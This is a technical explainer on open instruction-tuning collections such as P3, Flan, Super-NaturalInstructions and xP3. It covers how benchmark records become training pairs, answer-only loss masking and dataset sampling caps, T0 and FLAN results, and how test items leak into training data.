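# Instruction-tuning collections built from existing benchmarks: P3, Flan, OIG and OpenOrca, what they teach models, and how test sets get into training

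## How a benchmark becomes training data

Instruction tuning is a stage of training in which developers show a language model instructions paired with the answers they want. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers released several large open collections of these pairs, including P3, Flan, OIG and OpenOrca. Much of the material came from labelled datasets that other researchers had built to train and test programs on one narrow task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. The collectors rephrased each record as a request. Researchers also use datasets of this kind to test language models, and some of those test questions have ended up among the training pairs.

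### What a base model lacks

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text, before any instruction tuning. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer, or it may continue with more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) treat predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions as different objectives, and set out to train models for the second.

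The earlier workaround was to put examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompting, where the prompt holds only an instruction, from few-shot prompting, where it also holds worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. Neither changes the model's weights. Chain-of-thought prompting adds to each example the reasoning steps that lead to its answer. If Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the example shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, rather than giving only the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that this helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Developers have since put written-out reasoning into the training data itself, including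 for far smaller models.

Instruction tuning reduces the need for examples in the prompt. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a Google base model of 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. The untuned model handled plain instructions so poorly that they tested it with GPT-3's prompts instead. After tuning, it beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, all from types of task held out of the tuning data. Tuning helped on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks that amount to finishing a sentence. An instruction adds little when the task is already text prediction, so tuning seems to help mainly by improving how the model understands requests.

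The FLAN team needed many tasks to get that gain, and they judged that writing an instruction dataset from scratch would take too many resources, so they used 62 datasets that were already public. A labelled dataset already contains most of what a training pair needs. A translation record, for example, holds an English sentence and its French counterpart, and lacks only the request. A template, which is a pattern with slots for the parts of a record, adds the request to every record. In an afternoon, someone can write ten templates and use them to turn 30,000 labelled records into 30,000 training pairs.

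The distinction between base and tuned models has since become less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that from late 2023 the developers of several base models, including Qwen, reported using instruction data in pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, did this with Flan. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Flan, with items from evaluation benchmarks removed, made up about 17% of the 50-billion-token mix for the last phase of training the OLMo 2 base models. For the successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Flan made up 5% of a 100-billion-token mix and a newer instruction collection another 1.1%. A 2021 comparison of a model before and after instruction tuning therefore had a cleaner baseline than the same experiment would have today.

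### Which tokens count

During instruction tuning the model reads the whole pair, prompt and answer, but the training loss covers only the answer. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write it in the standard form, a negative log-likelihood with the prompt masked out:

$$L = -\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{answer}} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to make $L$ smaller.

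Suppose the prompt is "Please translate this sentence to French: The dog runs." and the dataset's answer is "Le chien court". Treat each word as one token, add the marker that ends the answer, and invent some probabilities:

| Token | Part | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Please … runs. | prompt | ignored | 0 |
| Le | answer | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| chien | answer | 0.8 | 0.22 |
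| court | answer | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| end marker | answer | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The loss is 1.94. If an update raises the probability of "court" from 0.4 to 0.8 and leaves the others in the table unchanged, the loss drops to 1.24. The prompt adds nothing to the sum, but every probability in the table depends on it. The model is given the correct earlier words, so the loss for "court" assumes "Le chien" even if the model would have written something else. The end marker counts like any other token, so a dataset of one-word labels trains a model to stop after one word.

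The effect of masking the prompt depends on the dataset. In the sample of Flan that Wang and colleagues used, the average prompt is more than eleven times as long as the average answer, so masking removes over nine-tenths of the text from the loss. In ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations posted by users, the average answer is more than eleven times as long as Flan's. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that divides the summed loss by the total number of answer tokens, which would give an average ShareGPT answer as much weight as eleven Flan answers.

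The convention is still to mask the prompt so that only the answer counts toward the loss, but it is not obvious that this is best. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the prompt as well as the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this has helped mainly when training examples are few or when prompts are long and answers short, as they tend to be in benchmark datasets. They tried 35 weightings of prompt and answer on each of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The standard mask never had the best average score, and the best weighting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure probably overstates the gain, because they chose each best weighting using the same benchmarks on which they report the improvement.

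### Where the answers come from

The formula does not depend on who wrote the answer. In the open collections, the answer is the dataset's own label, text written by a person, or the output of a teacher model, a stronger model whose answers are used to train another.

Benchmark labels are cheap, short and easy to check, but they limit the data to tasks that researchers once found convenient to score. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted requests to OpenAI's models by type, only 3.5% were classification, while 45.6% were open-ended generation.

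Human writers can cover those other requests, but they have to be paid. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for its labelling work and collected about 13,000 prompts with contractor-written answers. Ouyang and colleagues then compared a GPT-3 trained on these answers with versions trained on the FLAN data and on P3 (the P3 version is known as T0). Their labellers preferred the FLAN version in 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version in 26.8%. The test prompts came from OpenAI's own customers and were the same kind of request the contractors had answered, so the result shows that benchmark data is a poor match for chatbot use, not that it is worse for everything.

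A teacher model can produce long answers without paid writers. An OpenAI model generated the 52,002 pairs in Alpaca. A later version of the same size, with GPT-4 as the teacher, has answers two and a half times as long on average. One dataset in the survey by Wang and colleagues mixes sources, adding chains of thought that people wrote by hand to existing benchmark questions.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their equivalents in training data. The source of the answer matters less than one might expect, because the original question stays in the data even when a teacher model's paragraph replaces the label.

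### Two tests, and how training can spoil them

Two benchmarks recur in the history of these collections. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students gathered from practice exams and other free online sources. The evaluator counts the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer and reports the percentage correct, so guessing scores 25% on average. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with up to five worked examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none.

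BIG-bench consists of 204 tasks, contributed by 450 authors, that range from logic puzzles to tests of social bias (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 tasks and 6,511 questions on which no language model had beaten the average human rater as of 2022. Evaluators score it by multiple choice or by exact match with the reference answer. The best models had passed 90% by early 2025, so Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues built a harder replacement in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025).

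Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, used MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard as held-out tests to compare instruction collections. Such a comparison means something only if the tests really were held out, and that can fail in more than one way. Take a question from MMLU's high-school mathematics: 4 daps are worth 7 yaps, 5 yaps are worth 3 baps, so how many daps make 42 baps? (The answer is 40.)

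When the training data contains the exact test question, perhaps with different formatting, a model can answer it correctly from memory. Brown and colleagues worried about this in 2020 because large web crawls pick up test questions posted online.

**An equivalent item is present.** The training data contains a question about florins, groats and crowns with the same chain of exchange rates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this a semantic duplicate, meaning that the wording differs but learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. A search for matching runs of words will usually miss the duplicate.

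**The model has practised the type of question.** The training data contains nothing about exchange rates, but it has thousands of four-option questions answered with a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and say it is not malpractice. Instruction tuning on old multiple-choice datasets can hardly avoid it. It does harm when someone compares a model that has had this practice with one that hasn't and attributes the difference in their scores to knowledge.

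### The collections from 2020 to 2023

Longpre and colleagues divide the early collections into two waves. The first turned existing datasets into instructions or few-shot prompts, and the second merged those collections and added languages and chains of thought. Their timeline also shows how many of each collection's tasks reappear in Flan 2022, the merged collection they released. The table below gives the timeline's main entries. The task counts use each collection's own definition of a task, so they are only roughly comparable.

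| Released | Collection | Tasks | Of these, in Flan 2022 | Training examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2020 | UnifiedQA | 46 | 46 | 750,000 |
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | 61 | 61 | 620,000 |
| September 2021 | Flan 2021 | 62 | 62 | 4.4 million |
| October 2021 | P3 | 62 | 62 | 12 million |
| October 2021 | MetaICL | 142 | 100 | 3.5 million |
| April 2022 | Super-Natural Instructions | 1,613 | 1,556 | 5 million |
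| October 2022 | Flan 2022 | 1,836 | all | 15 million |
| November 2022 | xP3 | 71 | 53 | 81 million |
| December 2022 | Self-Instruct | unknown | unknown | 82,000 |
| December 2022 | OPT-IML Bench | about 2,207 | about 2,067 | 18 million |

Unlike the others, Self-Instruct is small and was written by a model. OIG and OpenOrca followed in 2023. OIG has 43 million instructions from 30 sources, while OpenOrca pairs Flan's questions with new answers from stronger models. The fourth column shows how heavily these collections drew on the same sources. A test question that slipped into one of the 2021 collections could pass into Flan 2022, then into OpenOrca, and then into the training data of any model trained on either, without anyone adding it again.

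## P3 and PromptSource: volunteers write templates for 177 datasets

BigScience was a year-long open research project that began at the AI company Hugging Face. In October 2021 it released the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), a collection of about 2,000 templates for English datasets. Volunteers wrote the templates in PromptSource, a browser tool the project had built for this purpose. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) trained a model named T0 on part of the collection. They tested whether training on many kinds of task helps a model with kinds it has not been trained on, and whether training on varied wordings makes it less sensitive to how a new request is worded.

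### One record, two wordings

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. One record in RTE, a dataset for this task, has the premise "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." and the hypothesis "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." Its label is 1, which in RTE means the hypothesis does not follow.

P3 has ten wordings for RTE. Each combines an input template, which holds the question with slots for the two sentences, a list of answer choices, and a target template, which picks a choice by its position in the list. Positions start at 0, so label 1 picks the second choice. Here is the record in two of the ten wordings:

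| | First wording | Second wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input template | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? Yes or no? | {premise} Question: {hypothesis} True or False? |
| Answer choices | Yes, No | True, False |
| Target template | {choice at position *label*} | {choice at position *label*} |
| Text the model reads | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Are we justified in saying that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? | No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Question: Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq. True or False? |
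| Correct answer | No | False |

The choices have to follow the order of the dataset's labels, which varies even among datasets for the same task. In CB, another inference dataset, 1 means contradiction and 2 means undecided, so the list is yes, no, maybe. In ANLI, also an inference dataset, those two labels are swapped, so the same question needs the list yes, maybe, no. An ANLI template that used CB's list would teach "maybe" for every contradiction, and the wording of the question would not reveal the mistake.

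Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022) chose Jinja, a language that web developers use to fill pages with data, for the templates in *PromptSource*. They had considered letting people write each template as a Python program, which would have allowed anything but made the results hard to analyse. Fixed rules would have been easy to analyse but too rigid for so many datasets. In Jinja, a template author can add a condition so that the tool skips records that don't suit the wording, or have it pick one answer at random when a question has several valid ones.

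### How the volunteers wrote P3

BigScience put out an open call, and 36 people from 24 institutions in eight countries responded. Most were machine learning researchers or engineers. Anyone with at least three accepted datasets became an author of the T0 paper. When the paper came out, P3 held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, an average of 11.7 per dataset. A "prompt" in P3 consists of an input template, a target template and notes. Bach and colleagues give slightly lower totals for January 2022, with 2,052 prompts and 170 datasets. They also count the parts of subdivided datasets separately, which gives an average of 7.6 prompts per part.

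The guidelines asked for grammatical wording that a fluent English speaker new to the task could understand. Contributors were free to be formal or playful. One template for a dataset of possibly duplicate Quora questions has the user pose as a site administrator asking whether to merge two posts. Reviewers removed templates that required counting or numerical positions, so a model had to copy out the words that answer a question instead of giving their place in the passage. The target had to contain only the answer, without an opening like "The answer is". Bach and colleagues had noticed in early experiments that templates tended to work worse if they did not list the valid answers, so they encouraged contributors to list them in some templates. Other contributors checked every submission before it entered the collection.

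Contributors could also write templates that change the task. A summarization record can become a request to write the document that a summary describes, and a quiz record can become a request for a question that fits a given answer. Swapping input and output in this way is called input inversion. Almost 30% of the templates in T0's training data change the original task. The T0 team left these templates out of its tests because the usual metrics and published scores apply only to the original tasks.

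### Sampling and training

The team started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 that had received extra training in next-token prediction, and trained it on templated records from 39 datasets. The datasets differ in size by a factor of about 100, so simply shuffling them together would produce a mix dominated by the largest. To prevent this, the team counted any dataset with more than 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates, so one with 10 templates counted as 50,000.

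Suppose such a dataset has 3 million examples and the only other one in the mix has 60,000. The large dataset would supply 98% of the training examples without the cap and 45% with it. As written, however, the rule doesn't cap a dataset of 490,000 examples, which therefore counts in full, almost ten times as much as a dataset of 510,000 with ten templates.

The team kept four kinds of task out of training: natural language inference, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun or a blank refers to), sentence completion (choosing the likeliest continuation) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word means the same thing in two sentences). They chose inference partly because most people find it intuitive without any training. The boundaries between tasks are a matter of judgement. Paraphrase identification stayed in training although it resembles inference. The team argued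 that, unlike an inference, a paraphrase must hold in both directions. They also cited earlier research in which training a model on Quora's duplicate questions before RTE, an inference dataset, made it worse at RTE.

The public release of P3 includes the inference, coreference and completion datasets used to test T0, according to BigScience's *Dataset Card for P3*. A developer who trains on the whole release can no longer treat these as held-out tasks.

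### T0 against GPT-3

To score the answers, the T0 team used rank classification. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each answer choice and takes the most probable one as its answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is an answer choice, and $c_j$ is its $j$th token. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.03 and "Yes" 0.02, and spreads the rest over other words, its answer counts as "No". Each additional token adds a negative term to the sum, so longer choices are at a disadvantage. The team did not correct for this.

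Rank classification doesn't show whether a model can answer in the required format. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, had T0 write its own answers to classification tasks from another collection, Super-Natural Instructions. The model produced one of the permitted labels only 65% of the time and scored 34%. When they restricted its output to the permitted labels, the score rose to 51%.

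The T0 team ran every original-task template for a dataset and reported the median score instead of searching for the best template. The published GPT-3 scores use a single prompt per dataset, which the team suspected was the best one found by manual tuning. T0 still matched or beat every size of GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although the largest GPT-3 has 16 times as many parameters. On RTE, T0's median was 81.2%, compared with a published 63.5% for GPT-3.

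The exceptions were Winogrande, a coreference test, and HellaSwag, in which the model must pick the right ending for a passage. FLAN had shown the same weakness on sentence-completion tasks, so the T0 team tried both tests again without instructions. The HellaSwag score rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, while the Winogrande score hardly changed.

The "9 of 11" result excludes a twelfth dataset, LAMBADA, on which T0 scored 40.5% at best, compared with 72.5% for a GPT-3 of similar size. LAMBADA requires the model to produce a missing word, and GPT-3's developers had grouped it with sentence completion. The T0 team left it out for good reasons. It has no answer choices, and GPT-3's developers estimated that 57% of its test examples had appeared in GPT-3's training data.

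They also searched T5's pretraining text for exact 16-token matches with their own test examples and checked the matches by hand. HellaSwag had matches for 912 of 10,000 examples, and Winogrande had none. In RTE, 5.2% of the hypotheses appeared in the pretraining text, mostly short facts such as the name of France's capital.

The team also tested the T0 models on 14 tasks from BIG-bench. On 13 of them, at least one T0 model beat every baseline, including Google language models up to six times its size. T0's gains over its own base model varied widely. Its score rose only from 50.0% to 51.8% on syllogisms, but from 31.0% to 55.4% on logical deduction.

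### More templates and more datasets

The T0 team then varied the number of templates per dataset. They compared the base model, which was trained on no templates, with models trained on one template per dataset, on all templates for the original tasks (5.7 per dataset on average), and on all templates including those for altered tasks (8.03 on average; this model is T0). Separately, they kept all templates and raised the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 (T0+) and 55 (T0++). The table gives median accuracy in percent, with an asterisk where the dataset was in the model's training data.

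| Test | None | 1 | 5.7 | 8.03 (T0) | T0+ | T0++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
| RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 65.0 | 84.8 |
| WSC | 57.7 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.7* |
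| Winogrande | 50.7 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| COPA | 55.0 | 87.5 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 93.8* |
| HellaSwag | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 | 85.8* | 85.7* |
| Story Cloze | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| WiC | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 70.0* |

Most of the benefit comes from the first template. Averaged over the 11 tests, the medians are 43.2% with no templates, 57.3% with one, 60.0% with 5.7 and 62.5% with 8.03. About half of the last gain comes from CB, one of the smallest datasets. In the full results, adding the altered tasks lowered the medians on all three sentence-completion tests (COPA, HellaSwag and Story Cloze) and raised the other eight, although the team wrote that nine rose.

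The team measured robustness by how much scores varied with the wording of the test prompt, using the interquartile range (the gap between the upper and lower quartiles). Training with one template per dataset did not consistently narrow this range. Increasing from one template to an average of 5.7 narrowed it on 7 of 11 tests, and increasing further to an average of 8.03 narrowed it on 8 of 11.

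More datasets helped robustness much less. Only the five inference tests (three rounds of ANLI, CB and RTE) remained fair for this comparison. The range shrank on one of the five when the team went from 39 datasets to 49, and on two when it then went to 55. The team also writes that all five medians rose at the first step, but in its full results ANLI's third round fell slightly, CB fell by 7 points and RTE by 16. All five medians were higher with 55 datasets than with 39.

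A narrow range of scores across templates is a poor sign of robustness if the scores are bad. When the team ran GPT-3 on their ten RTE templates, nine of them gave a median of 53% with a range of only 1.3 points, because GPT-3 was guessing. T0's robustness also has limits. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) collected new instructions from 36 graduate students and found that T0, Flan and Alpaca models all did consistently worse with wordings that were not in their training data.

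The FLAN team had reported that instruction tuning made 8-billion-parameter models worse at held-out tasks, but T0's method helped even at 3 billion.

### Former tests become training data

The T0 team deliberately trained T0+ and T0++ on datasets used to evaluate language models. T0+ adds ten that GPT-3's developers had used for evaluation, including HellaSwag, the science questions of ARC and the trivia questions of TriviaQA. T0++ adds six of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language-understanding tests, leaving out CB and RTE. The team disclosed this by greying out the affected scores in their results, and treated only inference and BIG-bench as held-out for T0++.

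HellaSwag's median score rose from 33.7% for T0 to 85.8% for T0+, whose training data included it. Both scores come from validation questions, which are separate from the training questions, so memorized answers do not explain the gain. Only part of the gain can be new skill at choosing endings, since T0 had already reached 57.9% without the instructions. WiC, the word sense test, rose from 57.2% to 70.0% when it was added to the training data. COPA did not rise when it was added for T0++, perhaps because T0+ had already been trained on sentence completion with HellaSwag and was near 94%.

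### Do the models understand the prompts?

Albert Webson, one of T0's lead authors, questioned whether such results show that the model reads the prompt as an instruction. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference to test this. Some describe the task properly. Others are misleading, such as a question about whether the premise is sports news, or irrelevant, such as a remark about overboiled bonito flakes. The "null" templates contain only the premise and hypothesis. A model that understands instructions as people do should do much better with a proper template than with a misleading or irrelevant one.

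The meaning of a template mostly did not affect the results. With a few examples to train on, models learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from proper ones, though null templates were much worse. Without any examples, T0++ was the only model whose scores differed significantly between proper templates and every other kind. Even so, it scored 78% on RTE when the question in the template was whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper templates. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes each time and scored 52.7%.

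The answer words mattered more than the instruction. A 3-billion-parameter T0 learned natural language inference faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper one with "cat" and "dog". People can learn arbitrary answer words like these in a few tries. Null and misleading templates did not work as well as proper ones, which counts against one explanation Webson and Pavlick considered, that the models ignore the template.

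In the T0 paper, Webson and his co-authors took no position on why prompts help. They claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks and that this training improves results on held-out tasks. Their evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because they tested no deliberately wrong templates.

Part of the objection rested on a guess about how people would respond to such prompts. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gave the same kinds of prompt to paid participants online. When the prompt was an irrelevant sentence about Middle English, participants defaulted to inference and scored 79%, close to T0++'s 83%. With misleading prompts, people did the task in the prompt, while T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to keep doing inference. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though unevenly. The evidence against T0 is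 therefore its response to misleading prompts, since people also did well with irrelevant ones.

Kung and Peng tested what instructions contribute during training. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-Natural Instructions, replacing each task definition with a list of permitted labels, or removing it entirely where answers are free text. The model did almost as well as with the full definitions, and a similar test on T0's data gave comparable results. With very few training examples per task, the tuned model scored 43% on classification, no better than random guessing among the permitted labels (42.6%), while the untuned model scored 13%. So much of the early gain comes from learning what an answer looks like. But their prompts for Super-Natural Instructions also contained two worked examples, from which a model can infer the task without a definition. T0 also learned more than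 the answer format, since it beat random guessing by almost nine points when restricted to the permitted labels.

More recent models, at least large ones, behave differently when the instruction conflicts with the usual task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum. They counted failures only on questions that a model got right under the normal instruction, because a model that didn't know the answer could give a wrong one without following the instruction. On a middle-school reading test, the 0.8-billion-parameter model still gave the correct option 96% of the time when told to give a wrong one, compared with 4% for the 27-billion-parameter model. But on one arithmetic dataset, the largest model failed to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter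 one.

Larger models are still sensitive to how prompts are worded. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy when only the style of the option labels changes, and traces the bias to the base models. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts with no apparent connection to the task. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best of these averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60% for a standard request to reason step by step. The model may still be able to follow instructions, because the question itself tells it what to do, but a good score with a given prompt is weak evidence that the model used what the prompt says.

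I agree with the T0 paper's interpretation that training on varied templates helped the model on new tasks, and that the meaning of the templates explains only part of the improvement.

### xP3: the same method in 46 languages

Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, extended P3 to 46 languages. Their collection, xP3, adds 30 multilingual datasets and new tasks such as translation and programming. Its instructions are in English even when the records are not. A variant, xP3mt, has machine-translated instructions for many of the non-English records. The team trained two families of multilingual models on these collections, BLOOMZ (up to 176 billion parameters) and mT0 (up to 13 billion).

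Training on P3, which is all in English, improved the largest BLOOM model by more than 50% on sentence completion across languages. Training on xP3, which is only 39% English, improved results further, even on English tasks. Training on translated instructions raised the largest model's accuracy on a multilingual inference test by about four points when the prompts were human-translated, but lowered it by about as much when they were in English.

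Most answers in xP3 are a single sentence or less, and models trained on it learned to give short answers. On HumanEval, a test in which the model completes Python functions, BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than its base model and succeeded on the first attempt 12.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the base model. The most effective remedy was to block the end marker until the answer reached a minimum length. This raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, by 9 points on a translation task.

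## Flan and Super-NaturalInstructions: from 60 datasets to 1,800 tasks

A month before BigScience released P3, a Google team released FLAN, which used nearly the same method and many of the same kinds of dataset. But extra templates helped T0 and made almost no difference to FLAN, and instruction tuning helped T0 at 3 billion parameters but hurt Google's models at 8 billion. Over the following year, the collections grew from about 60 datasets to more than 1,800 tasks, and experiments on the larger ones are relevant to both differences.

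### FLAN holds out whole clusters

Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering (answering without a passage to consult). They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review rather than classify one.

The FLAN team counted a test as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from the same task cluster, so it trained a separate model for each cluster it tested. The model tested on natural language inference was trained on the other clusters except paraphrase detection, which the team judged too close to inference. The T0 team kept paraphrase in its training data, so FLAN's inference scores come from a stricter test. But T0 is a single model with four kinds of task held out at once, whereas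 FLAN's results come from several models.

FLAN's classification prompts end with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. Wei and colleagues added the list to show the model which words to use, because rank classification can go wrong when there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "certainly" 0.15, "it does" 0.10 and "no" 0.25. The three ways of agreeing total 0.45, but rank classification compares only "yes" with "no" and picks "no".

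To keep large datasets from dominating, the team took at most 30,000 examples from each and sampled datasets in proportion to their size, counting any with more than 3,000 examples as having 3,000. A dataset with 30,000 examples is therefore sampled as often as one with 3,000, and three times as often as one with 1,000.

They also tested whether the instructions themselves matter. They trained one model on inputs and outputs alone, and another on inputs labelled only with the name of the task and dataset. Across four held-out task clusters, FLAN averaged 55.2, the model trained with names 46.6 and the model trained without names or instructions 37.3. The two comparison models were tested with instructions but had not been trained on them, which might explain their low scores. But the model trained with names still averaged only 47.0 when the test prompts used names too. Kung and Peng later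 found that T5 could do almost as well without task definitions, but most of their prompts included worked examples, and FLAN's did not.

Adding datasets helped FLAN much more than adding templates. Going from one dataset per cluster to four raised performance on held-out clusters by almost 10% on average. Going from one template to ten made little difference with one dataset per cluster and none with four. Wei and colleagues had written ten templates to stop the model from overfitting to one wording, and they suggest that a model of this size doesn't easily overfit to a single task. The T0 team attributes the result to FLAN's templates varying less in length and style than its own.

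FLAN still failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

### Super-Natural Instructions: a written definition for every task

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. This total isn't directly comparable with FLAN's 62 datasets, because one dataset can yield several tasks. The 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project, also used by-products of crowdsourcing, such as workers' ratings of question quality, and created synthetic tasks, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

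Each task in Super-NaturalInstructions has one long definition instead of many short templates. Definitions average 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 for a FLAN instruction. For tasks from existing datasets, contributors were to reuse the instructions that the dataset's makers had given to human annotators, if they could find them. Each task also has a few correct examples and, usually, some incorrect ones, with short explanations. Other contributors reviewed every submission, typically over four to six rounds.

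The team held out 12 categories containing 154 tasks for testing, and dropped any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. This left 757 training tasks for the English test. They trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, on these tasks. It generated free-form answers, which they scored with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the output.

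| Method | ROUGE-L on 119 unseen English tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Copy the answer of a worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, untuned (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 |
| T5 trained directly on the test tasks | 74.3 |

T0 scored only two points above its own base model. The team thinks this is probably because its training prompts look so different from the test prompts. Tk-Instruct was trained on the exact prompt format of the test, so its lead over InstructGPT comes partly from familiarity with that format.

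The team varied what the prompts contained in training and testing, using a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training prompts | Test: definition only | Test: two examples only | Test: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained only on examples did poorly when the prompt contained only a definition. A model trained on both definitions and examples did almost as well on prompts with only one of them as models trained on that format alone, and it got the best score when the prompt had both. Adding incorrect examples did not change that score, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6.

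Performance stopped improving at about 64 training examples per task, or about 48,000 examples across 757 tasks, from a collection of 5 million. Adding tasks kept improving it, which fits FLAN's result that datasets matter more than templates.

### Flan 2022 merges the collections

Flan 2022 combines FLAN's original data (now called Flan 2021), P3 and Super-Natural Instructions with new dialogue, programming and chain-of-thought data. Longpre and colleagues used it to study three techniques that the earlier collections had only partly applied. The table shows the prompt formats using an invented question, "A box holds 4 pens. How many pens are in 3 boxes?"

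| Format | The prompt contains | The model learns to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | The question | 12 |
| Few-shot | Two, three or five other questions with answers, then this question | 12 |
| Chain of thought | The question and a request to reason step by step | Each box holds 4 pens, and 3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12. |
| Inverted | The answer and the reasoning, with a request for the question | A box holds 4 pens. How many pens are in 3 boxes? |

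Most earlier collections trained a model for either zero-shot or few-shot use, but Longpre and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of prompt improved performance on both. They had expected a trade-off, especially in a small model. Making 5% of the training prompts few-shot markedly improved zero-shot scores, and adding 10% zero-shot prompts to a few-shot mix improved few-shot scores. Results were best when between 10% and 90% of the prompts were few-shot.

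The team added input inversions only for the new data, because the three older collections already contained inverted tasks. A dialogue becomes a request for the earlier turns of the conversation, and a program becomes a request for the problem it solves. For chain-of-thought records, they rearranged the question, reasoning and answer in every way that leaves at least one part for the model to write. They added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones.

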